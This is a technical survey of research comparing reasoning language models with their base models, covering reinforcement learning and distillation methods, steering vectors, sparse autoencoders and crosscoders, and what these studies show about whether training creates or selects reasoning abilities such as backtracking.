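# What comparing reasoning models with their base models shows about reinforcement learning

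## Reasoning models, their base models and the ways to compare them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It begins as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. Developers then train it further, mostly on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can check the answer. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. After this training, a model scores much higher on hard problems and writes far more per problem. It also rechecks its intermediate results and sometimes abandons one approach for another, which researchers call backtracking.

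It is easier to measure how far the scores rose than to establish what changed inside the network. The training may have built new skills, or the base model may already have had them and only learned when to use them. Researchers investigate this by comparing the trained network with its base, which they call model diffing. They need the parameters of both models, and OpenAI keeps those of o1 private, so the published evidence comes from open models, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

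### Training by reinforcement and training by imitation

The best-known method for reinforcement learning on reasoning comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero without giving it any worked solutions to copy. In each training step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, sampled at random so that they differ. A rule-based checker then assigns a reward by comparing the final result with the known one or by running the model's program against test cases. Answers that keep the reasoning between two designated tags earn a format reward of equal weight, but neither reward depends on the quality of the reasoning.

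The rewards for one question then become advantages, which measure how much better an answer did than its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and that, leaving the format reward aside, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update changes the model's parameters to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. To keep the model from changing too much at once, the training objective limits the credit for a large change in an answer's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek renewed every 400 steps. After 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, an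 American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If the 16 answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing, so this kind of training needs a model that already sometimes gets the right answer.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, used a simpler version on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models. At each training step, their model writes 64 answers to each of 128 questions. The reward is 1 if an answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, with no format reward and no penalty for drifting from the base model. They also removed problems that a language model solved too often or never. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. PPO generally blends these estimates over many steps, but with their settings the intermediate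 estimates cancel, so a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that point. Two tokens in the same answer can therefore have different advantages, whereas DeepSeek's method assigns one advantage to the whole answer.

Distillation, the other route, trains a base model (the student) to reproduce solutions written by a stronger reasoning model (the teacher). It uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability the student assigns to each token the teacher wrote, given the tokens before it. During training, the student doesn't sample its own answers or receive a score.

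Guo and colleagues sampled several solutions per problem from a partly trained version of DeepSeek-R1, kept only the correct ones, and removed those that were hard to read, such as those with mixed languages. This gave them about 600,000 reasoning samples, and they added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen models and Meta's Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on this data. They did not then train these models with reinforcement learning, although they expected it to help.

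For small models, distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, worked better than reinforcement learning and cost less. The DeepSeek team tried both methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation. Strong distilled models were cheap to make and free to download, which is probably a large part of why interpretability researchers have studied them so often.

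### The pairs of models

The table lists the pairs that matter most here and how each reasoning model came about.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training after the base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Open-Reasoner-Zero, same sizes | Reinforcement learning only |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill, same sizes | Distillation only |
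| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning |

All of these models except DeepSeek-R1-Zero appear in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison so far, with nine pairs. The last row, Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, is a mixed case, since its model card lists both kinds of training. DeepSeek-R1 itself, the teacher of the R1-Distill models, is also mixed. Its developers began with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, SFT and more reinforcement learning.

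A result on a distilled model is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because the two methods train on different text. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it produced itself, so each step shifts probability among continuations the model could already produce. Distillation trains a model to imitate another model's text. The loss is largest where the student gives the teacher's next token a low probability, so training pushes hardest towards the tokens the student was least likely to produce. Venhoff and colleagues argue similarly that a distilled model may have to change its internal mechanisms to follow a teacher, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive to use the mechanisms it already has.

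If something new turns up in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it may come from the teacher's reinforcement learning, from the conversational examples that came before it, or from imitation itself, and comparing the model with its base cannot separate these. The opposite finding, that a distilled model relies on something its base already had, applies somewhat better to reinforcement learning. One would expect a model trained that way to rely on it at least as much, though that remains an inference. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) avoided the difficulty by training their own models instead of using ready-made ones. They trained one copy of a base model by reinforcement learning and another by SFT, on identical data.

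Base models may already have learned some reasoning from their training data, which also complicates comparisons. Guo and colleagues report that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which they had not included deliberately. Partly for this reason, they repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The gains therefore do not require reasoning text from o1-type models, but such text may be the source of reasoning skill found in more recent base models.

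### What there is to compare

All of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, 1,536 numbers long in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and passes it through a stack of layers, 64 of them in QwQ-32B. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, in two stages. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text; then an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each position by itself. Leaving out some rescaling, a vector $h$ goes through one layer like this:

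$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Activations are the values a network computes at a given point as it reads a text. Unlike the weights, they change from one text to the next. Researchers look for features in the activations. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a learned unit representing one, that is active on a recognisable kind of input, such as French text or a sentence that casts doubt on the previous one. A space of 1,536 dimensions has room for far more than 1,536 nearly perpendicular directions, so features seldom line up with single numbers in the vector and take some work to find.

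Further training starts from the base model's weights and doesn't change the architecture, so layer 16 of the reasoning model can be matched with layer 16 of the base model. This makes three kinds of comparison possible.

Researchers can run the same text through both models and compare the activations. If the texts differed, the activations might differ only for that reason. Venhoff and colleagues, for instance, feed the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and mark the positions where the two models predict different next tokens. The drawback is that the base model then processes text it would rarely have generated.

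Researchers can also compare what matching layers compute by replacing some of one model's layers, such as the MLP layers, with the other's and checking which behaviours survive. This tests what a layer does, whereas activations mostly show what information is present.

Finally, one can subtract the base model's weights from the reasoning model's. This requires no text and captures every change in the weights, but a change in a single weight has no meaning on its own, and the share of weights that changed does not show how much the model's behaviour depends on them.

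### Steering vectors

Most of the special tools belong to the comparison of activations, and the steering vector is the simplest. To get one for backtracking, a researcher collects a set $P$ of token positions where the model is about to backtrack and a set $N$ of positions where it is not, records the activation $a$ at one layer for each, and subtracts the averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a(x)$$

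Subtracting one set's mean activation from the other's gives the difference-of-means vector $v$, and roughly cancels what the sets have in common, such as the subject of the problems. The researcher then adds a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream while the model writes, replacing each activation $a$ with $a + \alpha v$. If the model then backtracks more often, the direction has a causal effect on backtracking.

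Steering can also be used to compare the two models, by adding a direction found in one to the other. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B that makes the distilled reasoning model built on it backtrack. Such vectors can be computed from averages, but Venhoff and colleagues obtain theirs by optimisation, adjusting a vector until the steered base model predicts the token that the reasoning model would have written. Both methods require someone to decide beforehand, or find out by other means, which behaviours to look for.

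### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the active features' vectors to rebuild the original:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

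ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises a loss with two parts, here in the form given by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic's interpretability team:

$$L = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|$$

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every active feature, which keeps the number active at a time small and in practice tends to make each one easier to interpret. The penalty includes the length of the feature's decoder vector because training could otherwise reduce it by making activations tiny and decoder vectors huge.

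Dictionary sizes vary widely. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use about 250,000 features. Venhoff and colleagues allow between 5 and 50, fitted to the average activation of whole sentences, because they want broad types of reasoning step rather than fine linguistic detail. Size affects how far the result can be trusted. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained a 15-feature dictionary from five random starting points, 93.3% of the features matched between runs. For large dictionaries they cite a rate of about 30% from earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, so a large dictionary is only one of several workable ways to divide up the activations.

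Two separate autoencoders, one per model, would give two dictionaries with no correspondence between them. A crosscoder solves this by training a single autoencoder on both models at once. It takes in the activations of the base model $B$ and the tuned model $T$ on the same token, computes one shared set of feature activations, and rebuilds each model's activation with a separate decoder:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{B}_{\text{enc}}a^{B} + W^{T}_{\text{enc}}a^{T} + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{a}^{m} = W^{m}_{\text{dec}}f + b^{m}_{\text{dec}}$$

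$$L = \sum_{m \in \{B,T\}} \|a^{m} - \hat{a}^{m}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{m \in \{B,T\}} \|W^{m}_{\text{dec},i}\|$$

The last sum is designed to penalize the lengths of the two decoder vectors separately, so shrinking the other vector of a feature that is useful in only one model all the way to zero lowers the penalty. If the sum used the joint length $\sqrt{\|W^B\|^2 + \|W^T\|^2}$ instead, a short second vector would add almost nothing to the penalty, and few features would end up belonging to only one model.

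This makes the lengths of the two decoder vectors informative. The relative decoder norm of feature $i$ is the tuned model's share of their sum:

$$r_i = \frac{\|W^{T}_{\text{dec},i}\|}{\|W^{B}_{\text{dec},i}\| + \|W^{T}_{\text{dec},i}\|}$$

A relative norm of 0.5 means that both models share the feature, 1 means that it occurs only in the tuned model, and 0 means that it occurs only in the base model. For example, a feature whose decoder vector has length 0.2 in the base model and 1.8 in the tuned model has a relative norm of 1.8 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.9. Whether this feature counts as a product of the training depends on the threshold. Shi and colleagues treat features above 0.8 as almost entirely specific to the tuned model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call features "exclusive" only above 0.95 or below 0.05, and warn that features at these extremes often respond to several unrelated things.

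A feature with a value near 0.5 may still have changed, because the norm measures length and ignores direction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a crosscoder on a base model and its fine-tuned version. The shared features most often pointed the same way in both models, but others spread over a wide range of angles, some beyond 90 degrees, which the researchers interpreted as the same feature being used differently.

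## Three views of what reinforcement learning adds

Researchers have drawn three conclusions about what reinforcement learning adds to a base model: it selects among old abilities, it puts old representations to new use, or it constructs something new. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what it means for the base model to have "already had" an ability. For example, a feature that both models share but use differently can count as old or new, depending on how one defines a skill.

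### Selection

On the selection view, the base model can already carry out each kind of step that good reasoning needs, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to use each one. Venhoff and colleagues distinguish mechanisms, which are single operations such as verifying an intermediate result, setting a subgoal or backtracking, from heuristics, which determine which mechanism to use at a given point. They claim that reinforcement learning mainly teaches heuristics, and they limit this claim to models trained with reinforcement learning.

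The best argument that base models lack only the timing of reasoning steps comes from a hybrid model. In the hybrid, the base model writes, with its weights unchanged, and the reasoning model decides when and how to steer it. If timing is all the base model lacks, the hybrid should recover most of the reasoning model's accuracy. It closed about 76% of the accuracy gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning, and about 11% for the distilled ones. Each hybrid has only 5 to 15 steering vectors, far too few to hold the answers to hundreds of different problems, so the base model must be producing much of the reasoning within each step.

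Some researchers make the stronger claim that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can do. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Yue and colleagues reached this conclusion after finding that base models match or overtake their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. One can accept the claim about steps and still reject this one, since a whole solution needs many steps in the right order.

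### Repurposing

Ward and colleagues think that the base model already has the representation used for backtracking, and that training connects it to a new circuit, the part of the network's computation that turns a representation into behaviour. Pushing their distilled model along a particular direction makes it backtrack, but the same push doesn't have this effect on the base model, although the two networks differ only in their training. If the base model already had a complete backtracking circuit, the push should activate it.

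This is a good argument, but a failure to steer is weaker evidence than a success, because some other vector, or several together, might still make the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect that their direction is one of several signals that contribute. They also studied only one reasoning model, which was distilled.

### Construction

The construction view holds that training produces something the base model lacked. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) report that features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection occur in a distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but not in its base. They acknowledge that their method can fail to recognize a feature from the base model if training has rotated its direction.

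Other researchers look for new skills that reinforcement learning adds. In an ordinary language model, an apparently new skill may come from the pretraining text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed this doubt by pretraining a small transformer on symbol puzzles whose rules they generated themselves. Suppose the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". The pretraining data show each replacement separately. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model also turned "bae" directly into "a", skipping the intermediate "bc". No pretraining example had shown this valid shortcut. Such shortcuts let the model finish puzzles that were too long to solve one replacement at a time within the token limit.

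Abdulsalam and colleagues write that "the base model provides the ingredients; RL builds the procedures." The shortcuts appeared reliably only if the pretraining data had contained enough unbroken runs of such replacements. The same number of replacements, scattered through the data, did not have this effect.

For ordinary language models, most of the evidence for the construction view comes from long training runs. *RL Grokking Recipe* cites work by Liu and colleagues, who trained a model for an unusually long time and report that it learned letter puzzles that its base model did poorly on.

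### Four senses of "already in the base model"

Suppose a base model solving a word problem writes "5 + 8 = 16" and concludes that Jane has 16 apples. A good reasoner would check the sum, find 13 and correct the answer. Whether the base model "already has" the ability to check and correct its work depends on which of at least four tests is used.

Researchers usually test whether a model *represents* information by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to read that information from the model's activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on an instruction-tuned model, Gemma 2 2B, as it added three-digit numbers. On a set of problems, half of which the model got wrong, the better probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. The probes might have done the addition themselves, but this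 seems less likely because the two numbers were already easy to read at layer 5, while the sum was not. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the activations hold partial, noisy information about the right answer.

A model may also compute the right answer without using it. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four small instruction-tuned models that always computed sums like 5 + 8 correctly. But when the same wrong number appeared in both the sum and the conclusion, one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, judged only about 12% of cases correctly. It relied on attention in its lower and middle layers to compare the two written numbers, which matched, and it computed the correct sum only in higher layers.

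The behaviour may instead be *inducible*, meaning that changing the activations brings it out without changing the weights. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activation from layer 22, where the model has the correct sum, and added it at layer 1. The model then caught most of the errors it had missed. A steering vector is a harder test because it is the same for every problem, so it cannot supply the correct sum and the model has to compute it. Researchers also have to read the steered output, because the model may write "let me check" and then confirm a wrong sum, in which case the vector has induced the phrase but not the check.

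Or the check may be *sampled*, that is, it turns up in some of the answers that the unsteered base model writes. Say that it does so in 3% of them. The chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ answers is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^k$$

which is 3% for one answer and about 86% for 64. The same calculation underlies pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. Whether the base model "has" the ability in this sense therefore depends on how many answers one is willing to draw.

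Finally, the check may be *reliable*, meaning that the model rechecks the sum in nearly every answer where it has gone wrong, without rechecking every sum that is right. Under all three views, training improves reliability, and the improvement appears in benchmark scores when a model gets one attempt per problem.

These senses cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. A reliable behaviour will appear in samples, but a representation may have no effect on what the model writes. Steering can also push activations into regions that ordinary text never reaches, so a behaviour it induces may not appear in any practical number of samples.

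The claim that the base model could already check its sums can mean different things. One author may have read the 13 from the model's activations, while another may have steered the model and watched it correct the 16. Papers on real models differ in the same way. When Ward and colleagues credit the base model with latent reasoning, they mean that it represents something useful, although they could not induce the behaviour in the base model. Venhoff and colleagues mean that the steps can be induced. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, rely on samples. Their model gained 29 grade-school mathematics problems through reinforcement learning, and its base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

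The papers by Ward and Venhoff conflict less than they seem to. Constantin Venhoff and Neel Nanda co-authored both, and Venhoff's hybrid also recovered practically none of the gap on the pair of models that Ward studied, Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version.

### What each view predicts

The views part on four questions that experiments can address.

| Question | Selection | Repurposing | Construction |
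|---|---|---|---|
| Do the features exist before training? | Yes; training changes when they are active | Yes; training changes what they lead to | Some are new, or old ones combine into a new skill |
| Does steering the base model produce the behaviour? | Yes, and accuracy rises | No; the same vector works only in the trained model | It produces familiar steps, but not the new skill |
| Do small weight changes rule out new skills? | They make new skills less likely | No; a small change can connect old parts | No; a new skill may need few new connections |
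| Does the trained model solve problems the base never solves? | No, if the claim is about whole solutions; possibly, if it is about steps | Yes, where a problem needs the new circuit | Yes, even after heavy sampling of the base |

Finding a reasoning feature in the base model counts only against the claim that the features themselves are new. It doesn't decide between selection and repurposing, since both predict that the feature will be there. It also doesn't refute Abdulsalam and colleagues, because their model might build its shortcuts from existing features.

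Steering separates selection from repurposing much better, provided that the score measures reasoning. Du and colleagues used a score that also depended on formatting. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, found the features that had become more active, and added those directions to the untrained model. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. But correctness regardless of format changed only modestly, and most of the features they identified marked things like paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. When they instead added a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic, they recovered only a small part of the gain. This suggests that steering mostly got the model to present its answers properly, which is a rather uninteresting form of selection.

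The argument from small weight changes is weaker than it may seem. Venhoff and colleagues cite separate work by Ward and others in which a very small addition to the weights, a rank-1 adapter, recovered 73–90% of reasoning performance. Such an adapter adds the product of two vectors, $u$ and $v$, to a weight matrix $W$. For an activation $x$, the result is

$$(W + uv^\top)\,x = Wx + (v^\top x)\,u$$

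The adapter measures how much of direction $v$ the activation contains and adds direction $u$ in proportion. Adding $u$ could turn on an existing ability at the right moment, as in the selection view, but it could equally connect an old signal to a new behaviour, as in the repurposing view. Because the change is small, training is unlikely to have stored a lot of new information, but a new skill may not require much.

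In practice, saying that a base model "never" solves a problem means that it did not solve it within the number of samples drawn, which was 1,024 in the symbol puzzles. Abdulsalam and colleagues report Wu and colleagues' point that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers cannot amplify an answer that has zero probability. But a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, however small.

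A base model can fail on all of 1,024 samples even if it can already perform every step a problem needs but doesn't reliably choose when to use each one. Suppose a problem requires 20 correct choices of the next step, and the base model makes each choice correctly 60% of the time. The probability of getting all 20 right is $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000, so 1,024 samples would most likely contain no solution. If training only raises the accuracy of each choice to 95%, the model succeeds on about 36% of single attempts. A gap of this kind would refute the claim that whole solutions were within practical reach of the base model, but not the claim that it could already perform the individual steps.

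Training length also matters. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps after progress had seemed to stop, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A short run in which the model learns little beyond formatting is therefore poor evidence about what it would learn in a longer one.

To tell whether reinforcement learning selects among steps the base model can already take or builds new ones, researchers would have to search the trained model's solutions for kinds of step that the base model does not take even when steered. In the symbol puzzles, a program can find candidates by checking each line against the known rules. Ordinary mathematics has no such list of permitted steps, so the evidence there will be more indirect.

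## Whether base models already represent backtracking, verification and uncertainty

In its simplest form, the construction view predicts that a base model lacks the features used for reasoning, while the other two views predict that it has them. Most studies compare a Llama or Qwen base model with the R1-Distill model made from it, so they examine training by imitation. Their findings seem to conflict. Ward and colleagues found a signal for backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B, while Galichin and colleagues report that the same model has no features for much the same behaviour. Part of the conflict comes from methods that can make a feature that both models have look new.

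### A backtracking direction in the base model

To find their direction, Ward and colleagues used one language model to write 300 problems and R1-Distill-Llama-8B to solve them. They used GPT-4o to mark the sentences in which the solutions backtrack. They then ran both the distilled model and its base on these solutions and computed a difference-of-means vector for backtracking in each model, using all sampled positions as the comparison set.

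Activations taken at the word "Wait" might represent little more than that word. The team therefore also tried earlier positions, and vectors from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack worked better than vectors from the backtrack itself. If the model writes "So the next number in the sequence must be 64. Wait, is that too simple?", this window covers roughly the first five words, before the text shows any sign of a change of course.

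The most effective vectors in both models came from around layer 10 of 32. The base-derived and reasoning-derived vectors there have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas two random directions in this 4,096-dimensional space would typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Some resemblance is expected because the distilled model started from the base model's weights and both models processed the same text.

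The steering results are more informative. Adding the vector derived from the base model to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model backtrack about as often as adding the vector derived from the distilled model itself. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

So the base model's activations differ between sentences that lead up to a backtrack and those that do not. A network trained to predict text could plausibly learn this difference from human writing, where signs of doubt often come before a correction, without tending to backtrack itself.

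Steering a reasoning model strongly enough in any direction might make it backtrack. To check this, Ward and colleagues also steered with the average activation, random noise, an amplified copy of the current activation, and vectors computed from sentences that make deductions or set up the problem. The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any of these, but noise also made the model write "Wait" more often while its output stayed coherent. They don't explain why. The distilled model may have learned to backtrack when its activations look unusual, in which case the base-derived direction may be one of several things that trigger this response.

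They also tested whether the vector just makes the word "wait" more probable. A transformer multiplies its final residual-stream vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, which shows which tokens' scores the vector would raise directly. The base-derived vector from layer 10 does not directly raise the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers do, but they are worse at causing backtracking. The layer-10 vector must therefore act through later computation in the distilled model, and it probably represents something more abstract than a word.

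However, the direction is a poor detector of backtracking. It is active across much of the distilled model's text, including some places where the model doesn't backtrack, and it misses some cases of backtracking. The researchers therefore present their result mainly as an existence proof.

The failure to steer the base model also depends on how the researchers measured backtracking, as the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm". This is a reasonable proxy for the distilled model. When the researchers read the sentences it picked out, they judged about 83% to be real backtracks, although GPT-4o agreed on only 63%, and on 48% under strong steering. But a base model that never acquired DeepSeek-R1's verbal habits might abandon an approach by writing "this doesn't work" and score zero. The experiment therefore shows that the vector doesn't make the base model hesitate in R1's words, but it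 is weaker evidence that the vector leaves the base model's choice of approach unchanged.

### Features for doubt, reflection and "wait"

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on three pairs of Qwen models, each a base model and its distilled version, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, half from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and half from general text. At the middle layer, the two models in each pair shared most features. The average relative decoder norm was higher for the 14-billion-parameter pair, which may mean that larger distilled models have more features of their own.

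The features most specific to the distilled models included a self-reflection feature, active where the model doubts its reasoning and often writes "wait", and a verification feature, active where it checks a result. Some features at the base model's end of the scale also responded to reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark think these only track the token "wait", partly because manipulating them did not make the base model correct itself more.

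They also deleted features that are often active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively", and measured how each model's scores for those words changed. The scores fell sharply in the distilled models and hardly changed in the base models. However, the test favours this result because they deleted only features with a relative norm above 0.5. By definition, these features have a shorter decoder vector in the base model, so deleting them should remove less from that model.

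For the Llama pair, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder at layer 15 and searched it for features that raise or lower the probability of "wait". Deleting all 32,768 features one by one would have taken too long, so they estimated each feature's contribution from a gradient:

$$\hat{m}_j = f_j \,\left(v_j \cdot \nabla_a M\right)$$

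Here $M$ is the total probability that the distilled model gives to "wait" and its variants, and $\nabla_a M$ is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise $M$ fastest. The estimate multiplies the feature's activation, $f_j$, by how far its decoder vector, $v_j$, points in that direction. They averaged this estimate over 620 solutions, each cut off just before its first "wait", and kept the 50 features with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest.

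The base and distilled models shared many of the 50 features that promote "wait" and many of the 50 that suppress it. None of the promoting features belonged to the base model alone. Features specific to the distilled model were more common among the suppressing features, so distillation may have taught the model when not to write "wait" as well as when to write it.

The promoting features mostly respond to "wait" and "but" in passages of backtracking. The suppressing features are active during more varied behaviour, such as returning to an earlier step, expressing uncertainty or wrapping up. When Troitskii and colleagues steered the distilled model with promoting features, many of the features quickly reduced its output to little but strings of "wait". Steering with suppressing features could make the model restart the problem or repeat that it did not know.

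Steering these features did not clearly improve the answers. On 100 mathematics problems with a baseline accuracy of 81%, steering three suppressing features lengthened the median solution by 21 to 39% and left accuracy between 79% and 84%. Steering one promoting feature lengthened it by 45% and cut accuracy to 61%. The features influence how the model writes about its reasoning, but this does not necessarily make the reasoning better. The team did not steer the base model.

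Galichin and colleagues worked with the same distilled Llama model but used an ordinary sparse autoencoder, with 65,536 features, at layer 19. They compared R1's solutions with standard solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that R1 uses much more often and that indicate doubt or reflection. They then scored each feature by how much of its activation falls near those words and how widely that activation spreads across the ten. They read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

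Amplifying one of these features, number 61104, raised the distilled model's score on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, using a majority vote over four attempts. That is a gain of four problems out of 30, and it is the best result among ten features, nine of which the team had picked because they did well on another benchmark, MATH-500. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the largest gain was 2.2 points, and eight of the 46 features lowered accuracy by up to 4 points. Some of the features evidently affect reasoning, but the AIME result probably overstates how much. The gain did not come from longer solutions, since feature 61104 slightly shortened them on AIME.

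To find out whether the base model has these features, the team trained a new autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on web text. They then continued the training with reasoning text, the distilled model, or both, and searched each resulting dictionary for the 46 features. They counted a feature as present if its cosine similarity with any feature in the dictionary was at least 0.7.

| Model the autoencoder last trained on | Text the model read | Share of the 46 features found |
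|---|---|---|
| Base | Web text | 0% |
| Distilled | Web text | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning text | 4% |
| Distilled | Reasoning text | 60% or 51%, depending on the order of the stages |

Galichin and colleagues conclude from this that most of the features emerge only with reasoning training. The second row is a reason for caution, because the autoencoder found none of the 46 features when the distilled model processed web text, even though they came from that model. Web text contains few sentences like "Wait, let me check that", so a dictionary learned from it is unlikely to include a feature for them. The base model's 0% on web text is therefore no evidence that it lacks the features, and only its 4% on reasoning text is relevant to that question.

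### How a shared feature can look new

Crosscoders have a different problem. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many false "new" features to the penalty on decoder length. A simplified calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose a concept contributes an amount $C$ to the base model's activation, and the crosscoder uses one feature to rebuild an amount $p$ of it. The part of the loss that depends on $p$ is

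$$(C - p)^2 + \lambda p$$

and it is smallest at

$$p = \max\left(0,\; C - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The penalty thus subtracts the same amount from every contribution and reduces small ones to zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the concept contributes 1.0 in the tuned model and 0.3 in the base, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from each, so the crosscoder reconstructs 0.7 in the tuned model and nothing in the base. The feature then has a relative decoder norm of 1, as if training had created it, although the base model represents the concept at 30% of the tuned model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

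The penalty is also no lower for one shared feature than for two separate ones. For a shared feature, it is the sum of the feature's two decoder lengths. If the crosscoder instead learns one feature for the base model and another for the tuned model, active on the same tokens, the total penalty is identical, but each feature seems to belong to a single model. In their own crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found pairs like this whose features pointed in exactly the same direction.

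Their test for such errors, latent scaling, takes a feature's decoder vector from the tuned model, $d_j^{T}$, and fits it to the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{B} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \left\| \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{T} - a^{B}(x) \right\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{B}}{\beta_j^{T}}$$

The value $\beta_j^{T}$ comes from repeating the fit on the tuned model. If $\nu_j$ is near 0, the feature explains almost nothing in the base model, and if it is near 1, the concept is about equally present in both models.

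The team applied this method to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. By decoder norm, 3,176 features appeared to belong only to the chat model, but most failed the test. A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the most active features, instead of penalising decoder norm, largely avoided the problem. Minder and colleagues also mention similar effects in models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge.

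Even the better crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text. This limits its use for studying reasoning models, because the selection view predicts the second kind of change. Crosscoders can also miss real differences. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post by the same team, describes an autoencoder trained directly on the difference between two models' activations. The autoencoder accounted for 88% of the gap between the models' next-token predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

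The studies of reasoning models differ in how far they guard against these errors.

| Study | Did the base model read reasoning text? | Protection against false "new" features | Effect tested in the base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | Yes, the same solutions | Not needed, since they used no dictionary | Yes, by steering |
| Baek and Tegmark | Yes, in half of the training text | None reported | Yes, by steering and deletion |
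| Troitskii and colleagues | Yes | None, but they warn of the problem | No |
| Galichin and colleagues | In one comparison | They compare directions, not decoder lengths | No |

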